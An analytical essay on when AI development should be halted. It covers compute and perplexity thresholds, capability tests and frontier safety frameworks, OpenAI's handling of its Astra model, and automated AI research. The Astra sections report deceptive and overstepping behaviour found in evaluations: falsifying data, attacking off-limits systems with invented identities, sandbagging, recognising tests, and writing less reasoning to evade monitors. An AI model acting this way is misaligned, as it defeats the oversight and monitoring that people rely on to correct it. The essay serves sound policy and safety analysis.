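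The Future of Life Institute has borrowed directly from Asilomar. In January 2017, it held an AI conference at the same site, which produced 23 voluntary principles. Blue and Hogan find many of the principles vague and note that the institute reversed the original order of events. In 1974, scientists halted their research first, which gave them time to write rules. With AI, the principles came in 2017 and the call for a pause in 2023, when companies were already selling the technology.

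Blue and Hogan mainly object that, under the Asilomar model, the people who develop a technology decide what counts as a risk and the public is left to accept their verdict. They point to a third Asilomar meeting, held 25 years after the famous one, where participants, including many of the original organisers, agreed that the old model no longer suited biotechnology. Opinions had become too polarised for consensus, the fight over genetically modified food had shown that scientists' assurances of safety did not settle public concerns, and commercial interests had undermined the case for letting scientists govern themselves. All three problems are at least as serious in AI.

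Wider participation might make an AI halt more legitimate, but it would not be enough to make people obey it. The 2015 meeting on embryo editing included ethicists and lawyers as well as scientists, but nobody was in a position to enforce its statement, and He Jiankui ignored it three years later when he created gene-edited babies. The later demands for law and international oversight address that weakness more directly than another conference would.

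Berg credited Asilomar's success to its focus on plausible risks that technical experts could address. Some AI risks fit that description, such as agents escaping from a badly configured test. The risk of losing control of a system more capable than its makers fits it poorly, because experts disagree about which precautions would work. For that risk, the response to mirror bacteria is a better model than Asilomar. Scientists proposed stopping that research before anyone had a product to protect, and funders could refuse to support it without abandoning an investment. Most frontier AI research is long past that stage, but AI companies could still promise not to start kinds of research that none of them has begun.

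## Training compute and perplexity as measures of how far AI has come

Biologists could usually name the experiment they wanted to stop, but one AI training run produces many abilities at once, so proposals for an AI threshold often rely on a general measure of progress. The established measure is training compute. In November 2026, OpenAI proposed another, perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A developer can estimate both before training begins, when there is no model to test for dangerous abilities.

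### Estimating training compute

The usual estimate for pretraining is:

training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of parameters (roughly, the model's weights) and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) the model learns from. For each token, the model does about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter.

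Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. Multiplying these two numbers together and then by six gives an estimate of its training compute, 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

Many newer models use only part of the network for each token, so their N should count only the active parameters. Microsoft's MAI-Base-2 has 2.8 trillion parameters but uses 80 billion per token, according to Exame's *Microsoft usa 16 mil chips da Nvidia para treinar sua nova aposta* (2026). Counting all of them would overstate its training compute by a factor of 35.

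An outsider who doesn't know the number of training tokens can estimate compute from the chips used and how long they ran. Exame reports that Microsoft trained the model on 16,000 Nvidia GB200 processors for 38 days. If each can do about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second and ran at 40 percent of that speed, the total was about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The 40 percent is a guess, and at 20 percent the total would be half as large. An inspector with access to the data centre could estimate the total much more accurately.

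### What the existing limits trigger

Most compute limits impose duties on developers but let them continue training. The 10²⁶ figure became prominent in President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which required developers to tell the government about training runs above it. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but state legislators kept the figure. The only limit in the table that would halt training is in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

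| Limit | Where it appears | What happens above it |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | EU AI Act | The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, secure the model and report serious incidents |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | California's SB 53 | The developer must publish a report on each new model and report serious safety incidents; large companies must also publish a safety framework |
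| 10²⁶ FLOP | New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large companies must publish a safety framework and report serious incidents |
| 10²² FLOP | Draft treaty | Authorities monitor the training |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | Draft treaty | The treaty prohibits the training |

By these estimates, Llama 3.1 and MAI-Base-2 are both above the European limit and below the American ones. Exceeding the European limit only creates a presumption of unusual risk. A developer can argue that its model poses no such risk despite the compute, and the Commission can apply the same duties to a model below the limit. The Commission can also order a company to withdraw a model from the European market, but crossing 10²⁵ FLOP does not trigger this by itself.

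### How a fixed limit weakens

A fixed limit on training compute weakens as algorithms improve. Anson Ho and colleagues at the research organisation Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to predict text equally well had halved about every eight months since 2012, an almost threefold fall each year. Their range for the halving time was five to 14 months, so the yearly fall could have been less than twofold or more than fivefold.

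If the compute needed falls by a factor of r each year, the time it takes to drop from C₀ to C₁ is ln(C₀/C₁) / ln(r). An ability that first took 10²⁶ FLOP would take 10²⁴ after 4.2 years at a threefold yearly fall, or after 2.6 years at a sixfold one. The table follows the same ability over five years:

| Years later | FLOP needed, threefold yearly fall | FLOP needed, sixfold yearly fall |
|---|---|---|
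| 0 | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.7 × 10²⁵ |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 × 10²³ |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10²³ | 1.3 × 10²² |

If a model trained on 10²⁶ FLOP were dangerous, a legal threshold fixed at that level would miss equally dangerous models a year later, because they would need less compute to train. After five years at the faster rate, the training compute for such a model would barely reach the level at which the draft treaty starts monitoring.

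Microsoft may have provided a recent example of falling compute requirements. Its AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, told staff in October 2026 that the company had built a stronger pretrained model than the one behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, using a quarter of the compute, according to Mint's *Microsoft AI CEO claims its model beats OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 using less compute*. If the compute needed for a given performance fell threefold a year, a fourfold saving would take about 15 months. But the claim comes from a competitor of OpenAI, and Microsoft may have had better data.

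A regulator could lower the limit every year to keep up, but it would then have to watch many more developers. If an H100 chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would cost about $140 million, which few organisations can afford. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP would cost $1.4 million and take 1,000 chips about a month, which many companies and some universities could manage.

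A strict cap might itself slow the decay, though nobody has tried one. Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT found in 2025 that much of the past gain in efficiency came from changes whose advantage grows with the size of the training run, such as the switch to the transformer design that language models now use. Developers confined to small runs would benefit less from such changes and would find it harder to discover new ones.

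### Compute spent after pretraining

The formula covers only pretraining, so a rule that relied on it would not count the reinforcement learning that follows. California's law, however, counts later training towards its 10²⁶ total. The draft treaty sets a separate cap of 10²³ FLOP on training after pretraining, because a fairly small amount of such training can add a lot of ability to an existing model. A developer can also train a small model on a larger one's answers, which transfers some of the larger model's ability with far less compute.

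None of these training limits counts the compute used to run a finished model. Producing one token takes about two operations per model parameter. If the largest Llama 3.1 model wrote 100,000 tokens of reasoning on a hard problem and tried the problem 300 times, it would use 2.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, less than a millionth of its training compute. If each attempt had a 1 percent chance of success and the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would be 95 percent. For a task where success is easy to recognise, such as breaking into a computer, a model that almost always fails can therefore become useful to an attacker without further training.

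### What perplexity measures

A language model gives a probability to every token that could come next. To measure perplexity, testers take text that the model did not see in training and look up the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. They then average the negative logarithms of these probabilities. Researchers call this average the loss, or log-perplexity, and perplexity is its exponential:

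perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × Σ ln pᵢ)

Here n is the number of tokens and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the i-th token. If a text has three tokens and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the loss is 1.39 and the perplexity is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing between four equally likely tokens. If the loss falls from 2.0 to 1.9, perplexity falls from 7.39 to 6.69.

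Perplexity has an important advantage over compute as a threshold, because better algorithms don't weaken it in the same way. A perplexity threshold would still apply to a developer that reached it with a tenth of the usual compute. An employee of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, made this argument in a personal capacity, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. Developers also track the loss throughout pretraining, so they could stop a run before it crossed a limit. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from much smaller training runs.

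### The figures OpenAI published

OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, an essay by Jakub Pachocki published on 22 November 2026, gives the log-perplexity of the company's models since GPT-3.5. The test text is OpenAI's own code. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* describes it as a fixed snapshot that the company keeps out of training. The table adds the matching perplexities and the average probability of the correct token (a geometric mean), assuming that Pachocki used natural logarithms:

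| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Average probability of the correct token | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% | GPT-3.5: fluent conversation |
| 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% | GPT-4: useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.80 | Below 2.23 | Above 45% | Transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% | Groundbreaking answers to open problems in mathematics |
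| 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | 50 to 51% | Further transformative abilities, not yet known |

Between the first ChatGPT and a model that does original mathematics, the average probability of the correct token rose by only ten percentage points. Nobody could have predicted this advance from the probabilities alone, and Pachocki says it was not clear beforehand which abilities would appear at which level. His prediction for 0.68 to 0.70 extends the recent pattern. He doesn't know what the new abilities will be, and adds that developers may not be testing for them.

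Pachocki wants developers to agree on a first limit, measured by perplexity and other things, and to promise not to cross it until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Further limits would follow. He does not propose 0.70 as the limit, but by the time anyone first uses a model near the 0.68 to 0.70 range, he wants shared rules in place for evaluating such models and for attacking developers' arguments that the models are safe.

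He wants to hurry because he thinks AI could start producing many improvements to pretraining as early as 2027. OpenAI's loss fell steeply in 2026, which he attributes mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and less to automation.

### Limits that move

Eight days later, Altman and Brockman built on the essay in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposes limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could rise as human capabilities and confidence in safety techniques grow, according to Mint's *People must remain in control of future*. Developers would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold, and the first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Altman and Brockman call perplexity OpenAI's "closest approximation of model IQ", as Constantin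 (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

A fixed limit may be too strict or too loose, so it is reasonable to raise the limit only after a successful demonstration of safety. But this protects people only if a developer can fail the demonstration, and OpenAI concedes that interpreting the standards will take some judgement. The proposal includes a reason to stop and something to measure, but Constantin notes that the statement does not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

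Letting limits rise with human capabilities could also be circular. If those capabilities include what people can do using AI, each better model would help raise the limit for the next one.

Perplexity doesn't seem able to measure AI "relative to people". Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found in 2022 that humans were worse at predicting the next token than even fairly small language models of the time. By that measure, AI passed people years ago, long before it could do most of their work. OpenAI would need another test to say how far ahead of people a model is.

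The two companies' proposals are closer on measurement than on who should decide. Amodei welcomed the perplexity metric as a step towards a common measure, according to Diario TI. But he wants the requirements to be set by law, while OpenAI's plan relies on agreement between laboratories.

### What a perplexity limit could miss

Pachocki admits that perplexity leaves out improvements made after pretraining, and that step-by-step reasoning makes models drastically more capable without lowering it. This is a serious fault in a threshold. Mowshowitz reads OpenAI's graph as showing that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differed little in pretraining, although they came out almost three years apart. A limit slightly below GPT-4's log-perplexity might therefore have allowed GPT-5.2, along with nearly all the progress from reasoning models. A developer could even exploit this by ending pretraining just short of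 the limit and using the rest of its compute for reinforcement learning.

Comparing perplexity between laboratories is difficult too, partly because they divide text into tokens differently. Suppose one laboratory splits a file into 250 tokens and its model has an average loss of 1.0 per token. A second laboratory splits the same file into 200 tokens and its model has an average loss of 1.25. The perplexities are 2.72 and 3.49, so the first model looks better. But both models have a total loss of 250 on the file, so they predict it equally well.

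Suleyman suggested reporting bits per byte instead, which divides the total loss by the length of the file in bytes and by ln 2. Both models in the example would then score 0.36. Microsoft has already made one direct comparison, because it uses OpenAI's tokens and had permission to use OpenAI's test text. Its model scored a log-perplexity of 0.819, which Suleyman put "in the same ballpark" as GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. In October, he had told staff that Microsoft's model was stronger.

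Even with a common unit, the result depends on the text chosen. A model trained on a lot of software will do well on OpenAI's code, but that is little evidence of what it knows about biology. Diario TI points out that outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's figures, because they come from internal code. Publishing the code would let others check the figures, but it would also let developers train on the test. An independent body could avoid this problem by keeping a secret collection of texts and running every company's model on it.

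Nobody knows the lowest possible loss either, though it must be above zero because some of any text is unpredictable. Going from 0.76 to 0.68 on OpenAI's code would remove half of the avoidable error if the floor were 0.60, but only about a sixth if it were 0.30. A threshold set below the floor would never trigger, however capable models became. Pachocki expects small improvements in perplexity to bring larger gains in intelligence as models approach the floor, so equal steps in the measure would become more dangerous over time.

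Perplexity is also less closely tied to ability than the table suggests. Mowshowitz accepts that the mathematical breakthroughs arrived with the 0.76 model but doubts that this shows the lower perplexity caused them, since other parts of AI development were improving too. He reports that Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, suspects that the shape of OpenAI's curve may come from how the company measured it. Mowshowitz thinks this is unlikely, but possible partly because there was little test text.

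These faults would be less harmful if crossing a threshold triggered tests of the model instead of an immediate halt. A false alarm would then lead to a few weeks of testing, not a cancelled training run. Some dangerous models could still be missed, but a rule could reduce that risk by requiring tests whenever a model passes a compute or perplexity limit, and again after each large round of later training. The decision to halt would depend on whether the tests can detect dangerous abilities.

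## Tests for dangerous capabilities as stopping thresholds

Training compute and perplexity can suggest that a model may have become dangerous, but only tests of the model itself can show what it can do. Developers already run such tests under their safety frameworks. The tests are much better at showing that a model has an ability than at showing that it lacks one.

### How a developer builds a threshold

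A developer starts with a harm it wants to prevent and identifies the abilities a model would need to cause it. It then builds a test for those abilities, chooses a pass mark and decides in advance how to respond if a model reaches it.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) does this for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. At the "High" level, a model needs safeguards before release. At the "Critical" level, it needs them during development too. Anthropic took a similar approach in its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023 and since rewritten. The table follows one threshold from each company, taking Anthropic's wording from *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024):

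| Step | OpenAI: Critical cyber ability | Anthropic: help with biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Name the harm | Someone acting alone causes a catastrophe by hacking military or industrial systems | Attackers outside government cause "catastrophic harm" with a biological weapon |
| Derive the ability | Finding and exploiting unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or inventing and carrying out a new kind of attack from a general goal | Giving enough help to "substantially increase the risk", compared with search engines and textbooks |
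| Build a test | Automated tests, then closer study by experts | At first, questions about such weapons; later, trials in which people plan one with the model's help |
| Set a pass mark | A test score chosen beforehand, then "holistic judgment" | The company's view of what counts as a substantial increase |
| Attach a response | "Halt further development" until OpenAI has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard | Protect the model from theft and from prompts that get around its refusals |

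Setting the threshold is the hardest step, because nobody has a reliable way to turn a test score into a probability of disaster. Suppose an attack has three stages, and an amateur has a 10 percent chance of completing each. The whole attack then succeeds once in a thousand attempts. A model that raises the chance to 90 percent at the first stage increases that to nine in a thousand, and a model that does so at all three stages increases it to 729 in a thousand. A test of the first stage alone couldn't distinguish between these two models. Jackson and colleagues report that the EU's code of practice calls on developers to do "state of the art" risk modelling but doesn't define the term, and that experts disagree about what would qualify.

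Both companies therefore rely on judgement. At OpenAI, an internal group of leaders reviews the results and makes a recommendation, which top management can reject.

OpenAI's condition for resuming is also weak. Read literally, it lets the company end the halt by writing down a standard for safeguards, though other passages require the safeguards to work. The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out that OpenAI had not yet worked out its response to Critical abilities. In the framework, OpenAI said it expected to update the document before any model had such abilities.

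### Karnofsky's tripwires

Companies published their first thresholds with little explanation of how they had chosen them. Holden Karnofsky, writing for the Carnegie Endowment, tried to supply the reasoning. He calls such a threshold a tripwire, meaning an ability that should trigger costly precautions, and a delay if the precautions are not ready. He looked for abilities that might appear fairly soon, had a plausible route to at least tens of billions of dollars in damage, and needed precautions that would be hard to put in place. Help with fraud might not qualify, because banks could respond to early cases by improving their defences. He proposed six tripwires:

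- guiding an amateur through making and releasing a chemical or biological weapon of mass destruction
- helping a state with moderate resources to deploy far more damaging weapons of this kind
- making professional persuasion far more effective for the money spent
- greatly strengthening the cyber operations of a state with moderate resources
- greatly speeding up the discovery or use of valuable software flaws
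- automating AI research or greatly speeding it up

Several of these resemble thresholds that companies already had. OpenAI's framework, published four months later, also covers weapons, hacking and AI research, but OpenAI dropped persuasion because it decided the risk did not fit its criteria. How OpenAI defines severe harm therefore partly determines whether a model that could swing elections would give the company a reason to stop.

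Karnofsky's most useful idea is the limit eval, the hardest test of an ability that anyone could run within a year or so. For biological weapons, the model might have to guide an amateur through a safe task as difficult as making a weapon. Because this would be slow and expensive, developers mostly use cheaper tests of skills that the hard task requires. A model that cannot answer basic questions about growing germs will not be much help to an amateur in the laboratory, but answering them all does not show that a model could guide one through the hard task.

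Karnofsky thinks that if a model also passes the limit eval, developers should assume it may well have the dangerous ability, since they have no harder test to give it. He admits that his tripwires are educated guesses, but he sees no reason to wait for a consensus before setting limits, since companies are not waiting for one before they build more capable models.

### What the frameworks promise

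A threshold can halt research only if the developer has committed to halting. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 developers' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 percent, with Anthropic's framework highest at 34 percent and Cohere's lowest at 8 percent.

Most of the frameworks used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" about major decisions such as pausing development, and they did not make clear who had the final say. Every company scored below 25 percent for defining how much risk it would accept.

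Several companies also measure their risk relative to competitors. OpenAI's framework allows it to relax its safeguards if a rival releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would have to announce the change, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and remain more protective than the rival. If every company had such a clause, one careless developer could still give all the others grounds to relax their safeguards.

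The scores are low partly because the standard is demanding, and SaferAI, which made the assessment, developed much of that standard itself. The scores also cover only the companies' written frameworks, and a company might act more or less carefully than its framework suggests. Still, a framework that combined the best practices of all 12 would have scored 54 percent, so most companies could have tripled their scores by adopting one another's best practices.

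### Why a reassuring test can be wrong

Tests can miss an ability that a model has. To make this less likely, OpenAI gives the model the best available tools and tests a version that rarely refuses. Its framework still treats any one round of testing as a "lower bound" on what people may later get the model to do. *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which a team of AI agents did 4.3 times as well as single agents on a test involving software flaws. A developer that had tested only single agents would have seriously underestimated the risk.

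A model can also behave differently when it recognises a test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes results from Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception. At the highest reasoning effort, Astra's written reasoning mentioned being tested in about half of Apollo's samples. At a slightly lower effort, the figure was 41 percent, compared with 28 percent for the older GPT-5.5. In OpenAI's simulations of ordinary programming work, the rate was about 10 percent for Astra and 3 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Models may recognise tests more often than these figures show, since they can do so without writing it down.

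Recognising a test does not always change how a model behaves. Astra misbehaved seriously about half as often as Sol in the programming simulations, and the gap was just as large when OpenAI left out every task in which either model had mentioned being tested.

Test awareness also matters less for tests of ability than for tests of behaviour. If a model breaks into a well-defended browser, it has that ability whether or not it thought the browser was real. But a model could hide an ability by doing badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. When OpenAI told Astra to sandbag, it seemed able to evade even monitors designed to catch this.

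### From "it can" to "we cannot rule it out"

A test that finds no dangerous ability is weaker evidence than one that finds it. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that a new model has a dangerous ability, and the tests detect the ability 60 percent of the time when it is present. If the tests find nothing, there is still about a 15 percent chance that the model has it. If the tests detected the ability 95 percent of the time, that chance would be about 2 percent.

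When models failed even easy tests for dangerous capabilities by a wide margin, the results were reassuring. As models improved, the easy tests stopped being reassuring, but proving that a model could help cause a disaster would have taken a long and expensive experiment, or an actual attack. Developers had to decide what to assume in the meantime.

In May 2025, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 stronger protections because it could not rule out that the model needed them. In the company's trial, participants planning how to acquire a biological weapon scored 63 percent on average with the model's help and 25 percent without it. Google had already set a warning level below its cyber threshold. Newman and colleagues report that Gemini 2.5 Pro passed the warning level that spring, and that Google began preparing safeguards in case a later version crossed the threshold.

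If developers act when they cannot rule out a dangerous capability, they no longer have to wait for proof of danger, which may come too late. This will produce more false alarms, because a company with poor tests cannot rule out much. It also gives companies a reason to improve their tests, since better ones would clear harmless models. But Anthropic and OpenAI have both responded to this kind of doubt mainly by adding safeguards, so in practice the new wording has led to earlier precautions but not to an earlier stopping point.

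### How OpenAI handled Astra

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. The test results had come in over the previous few days, and OpenAI had reached its conclusion the night before. It tightened security around the model and paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet the new controls.

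OpenAI had expected to update its framework in time, but did not. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that the company was still rewriting the document, most of which dated from 2023. OpenAI was therefore still working out how to handle a Critical model when it probably already had one.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published the same day, describes some of the new safeguards. Automated monitors watched Astra whenever it used tools and alerted staff to likely violations of critical security boundaries. If staff could not establish within 30 minutes that an alert was a false alarm, they were expected to pause the activity. This rule applies a "cannot rule out" threshold to individual activities. OpenAI also paused some training but let other work on Astra continue.

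OpenAI concluded on 1 September that Astra had reached the Critical level (*Path to Astra*, 2026). The model had scored 100 percent on a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI worried that it might have seen the answers in training, so the company built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public only that summer. Astra did much better than Sol on this test, and it also discovered and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In separate work led by experts, Astra broke out of a well-defended browser to run commands on the underlying computer, and took full control of a well-defended operating system from an ordinary user's account.

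This is strong evidence of a dangerous ability, though a browser and an operating system are fewer than the "many" critical systems in OpenAI's definition. OpenAI had to judge how far the results would generalise, and it chose the more cautious answer.

Two days later, OpenAI released Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls it "the most capable model we have ever broadly deployed", so the release was limited only in its cyber features. At first, only a small group of testers could use it for advanced cyber work. In OpenAI's tests with prompts designed to get around its refusals, Astra refused 91.5 percent of forbidden cyber requests, up from 59 percent for Sol, leaving the rest for other safeguards to catch. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that these safeguards could also interrupt legitimate work, even when it was unrelated to security.

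Less than four weeks passed between "cannot rule out" and release. The threshold led to real precautions and some delay, but it did not halt the model's development. Whether OpenAI broke its own rule is arguable. "Cannot rule out" is not the same as reaching the threshold, and when OpenAI announced that Astra had reached it, the company also said that its safeguards were sufficient. A company that decides both whether a model has reached the threshold and whether the safeguards are sufficient can announce the two decisions together and never have to halt.

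OpenAI has since applied the Critical rating to a second model. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that the company released a specialised hacking model to a few vetted customers on 5 November. Its researchers had used the model to find 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in Mozilla's Firefox browser, which Mozilla has begun fixing. A complete halt at the Critical level would have given up that benefit, although attackers with a similar model could have found the same flaws.

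### What the outside testers could establish

The system card also describes outside tests of how Astra behaves, which matters because a model that can carry out cyberattacks is more dangerous if it will do so without permission. In its own test, OpenAI gave Sol and Astra a chance to cheat on very difficult hacking problems by attacking nearby systems that were off limits. Sol attacked them about 55 percent of the time and Astra never did.

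The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, got a more worrying result from a different simulation. It gave Astra difficult security challenges in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't say whether the internet was off limits, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled out internet access more explicitly. Its methods included inventing false identities to win the trust of software developers and slip malicious code into their projects.

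The institute could not tell whether Astra would do the same in the real world. The model often considered that the environment might be simulated, and it sometimes spotted errors in the simulation. The result would be much less worrying if Astra attacked only when it correctly concluded that it was in a simulation. But models from other companies have caused real security incidents after wrongly concluding that their surroundings were simulated. The institute also warned that it had tested only a narrow range of bad behaviour.

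Apollo had three days to test Astra. In a simulated research task, the model falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while Sol had done so in 36 of 100. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way about whether it was well aligned, because the testing was so short and the model so often recognised that it was being tested.

Anyone using these tests to decide whether to stop would have learned that Astra could attack outside systems in a simulation and that it usually obeyed a clear instruction not to, but not how often it would attack them in real use.

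### Stopping when developers can no longer check a model

A capability threshold covers only harms that somebody has thought of. OpenAI's proposal of 30 November would avoid this problem by basing the first threshold on whether developers can still monitor a model.

OpenAI uses "monitorability" to mean how well its monitoring systems can be expected to notice when a model misbehaves. To measure it, testers collect cases of misbehaviour and count how many an automated monitor catches. The monitor may see the model's written reasoning, its actions or both. Actions alone are often enough to reveal highly destructive behaviour, such as deleting a company's files. They reveal much less about sandbagging, because a model's deliberate mistakes can look the same as accidental ones.

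With a threshold of this kind, developers would not need a complete list of dangerous abilities, and they could resume work once better monitoring had restored the share of misbehaviour they catch, even if the model was as capable as before. Research would also stop at about the point where other tests became untrustworthy, since testers rely on a model's written reasoning to tell whether it is trying its best. But the threshold would do little about someone who steals a model and runs it without monitoring, so it could not replace thresholds for weapons and hacking.

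OpenAI reports that Astra is already substantially less monitorable than earlier models. Astra can do much more without writing out any reasoning, so a monitor has less to read. The UK institute's results suggest that the tasks it can complete this way may be about ten times as long as before. Astra also has more control over what its reasoning contains. In one test, just telling it about a monitor led it to write less, which sometimes let it escape detection.

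Most of the evidence for the decline comes from tests in which OpenAI told Astra to evade its monitors, so the decline does not mean that Astra is hiding a plan. OpenAI also found no sign that Astra could conceal complicated reasoning inside innocent-looking text. But the company warns that if the trend continues in later models, it would probably soon be much less confident that it could detect many kinds of misbehaviour.

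OpenAI released Astra anyway, arguing that the model was more likely than Sol to respect safety restrictions. The same decline in monitorability makes some of the evidence for this less reliable. In its simulation of 54,218 programming tasks, OpenAI's monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. The monitor judged each case by reading the model's reasoning, and Astra's reasoning is less likely than Sol's to contain incriminating information. If the monitor caught 90 percent of Sol's serious misbehaviour but only 42 percent of Astra's, the two models misbehaved about equally often. There is no evidence that the catch rate fell that far, and Astra also did better on tests that counted only its actions.

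Developers would have to agree on a numerical threshold to use monitorability as a stopping rule. Pachocki's proposal refers to "a certain concrete milestone" in monitoring, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development*. A simple rule might halt the training of more capable models whenever monitors catch less than 95 percent of the misbehaviour in a standard set of cases. As with a shared perplexity test, outsiders would need to keep those cases secret, because a developer could otherwise train its model to be open only about the behaviour they cover.

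The length of such a halt would be hard to predict. Astra's control over its written reasoning grew during reinforcement learning, and OpenAI is still investigating why. It is also studying ways to detect misbehaviour from a model's internal activity instead of its reasoning, but says there is "real uncertainty" about whether any of this work will keep future models monitorable.

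## AI that does AI research as the point to stop

A worrying test result is only useful if developers have time to act on it. AI that does AI research could leave them too little time, which is why many people would put the stopping point there.

Suppose a developer builds a new generation of models every 12 months and needs three months to test each one. If AI doubles the pace of research, a generation takes six months and the testing still fits. At five times the pace, a generation takes about ten weeks, so testers are still working on one model when the next, which that model helped to build, is ready.

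Faster research would bring other dangers closer too. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, and 20 called automated AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. One of them said that it "just speeds up other threat models".

AI could speed up AI research a lot because skilled researchers are scarce. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* quotes Tom Davidson of the nonprofit Forethought, who thinks fewer than 100 top researchers may be behind today's biggest advances. A company with an AI system as good as those researchers could run thousands or millions of copies of it.

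Davidson (2025) adds in *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* that chips currently slow the race. Developers have to wait for new chips or for the money to buy them, and rivals can roughly judge a company's progress from how many it owns. Rapid progress in software would remove both the delay and this way of judging progress. He also worries that a misaligned AI could quietly sabotage the research so that its successors are misaligned as well.

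### How the loop works

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, describe a loop that runs roughly like this:

1. Researchers find a better algorithm, which gets more ability out of the same training compute.
2. The developer uses it to train a more capable model.
3. That model helps the researchers find further improvements faster than the old model did.
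4. The improvements go into the next model, and the loop starts again.

The loop can exist for years without running away. Whether it does depends on the strength of each link, which economists measure with an elasticity, the percentage change in one thing when another rises by 1 percent. If the number of staff and the amount of computing power stay fixed, progress keeps accelerating by itself when:

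a + (b × c) > 1

Here, a is the effect of better algorithms on the rate at which researchers find further improvements, leaving aside help from AI. The effect of AI capability on that rate is b, and the effect of better algorithms on AI capability is c. The limit is 1 because growth is measured as a percentage. If algorithms become 1 percent better and improvements also arrive 1 percent faster, algorithms keep improving at the same percentage rate.

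Suppose a and c are both 0.5. If b is 0.8, the total is 0.9 and progress gradually slows. If b rises to 1.2, the total is 1.1 and the growth rate keeps rising. In industries from farming to semiconductors, a is well below 1 because ideas get harder to find, so the total can exceed 1 only if AI's help makes up the difference.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate how close AI is to that point using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests into one number. They calculate that the acceleration can sustain itself only if each extra point on the index makes AI research at least 15 percent more productive. Since coding agents appeared, each point has raised productivity by about 9 percent. At that rate, a ten-point gain would make research about 2.4 times as productive, short of the fourfold increase needed.

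By this estimate, AI had not reached the point of self-sustaining acceleration by September 2026, though the 9 percent has been rising. The estimate is rough because it relies on reports of how much AI helps engineers, and because there are no public data on how much computing power developers use to run AI for research. Published estimates of how fast algorithms improve also range from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year, partly because they cover different sizes and stages of training. Given this uncertainty, the gap between 9 and 15 percent is not very reassuring.

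The formula also shows why full automation is a poor trigger for a halt. A company could automate all its research and still see progress slow if the difficulty of finding new ideas rose fast enough, although the mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" cause an intelligence explosion. Progress could also start to accelerate by itself while people still did part of the work. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Amodei calls it "dangerous and ill-advised" for any company to let a model build its successor with no human involvement. A rule that banned only this would still allow any acceleration that began before full automation.

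Some accelerations would stop without any rule. If two processes each account for half the cost of training, and AI makes one of them almost free, the total cost falls by only about half. The other process then limits progress unless AI can improve it too. Experiments could be such a limit, since by one estimate they used 90 percent of OpenAI's computing power for research and development in 2024. A temporary acceleration could look the same as the start of a runaway loop for months.

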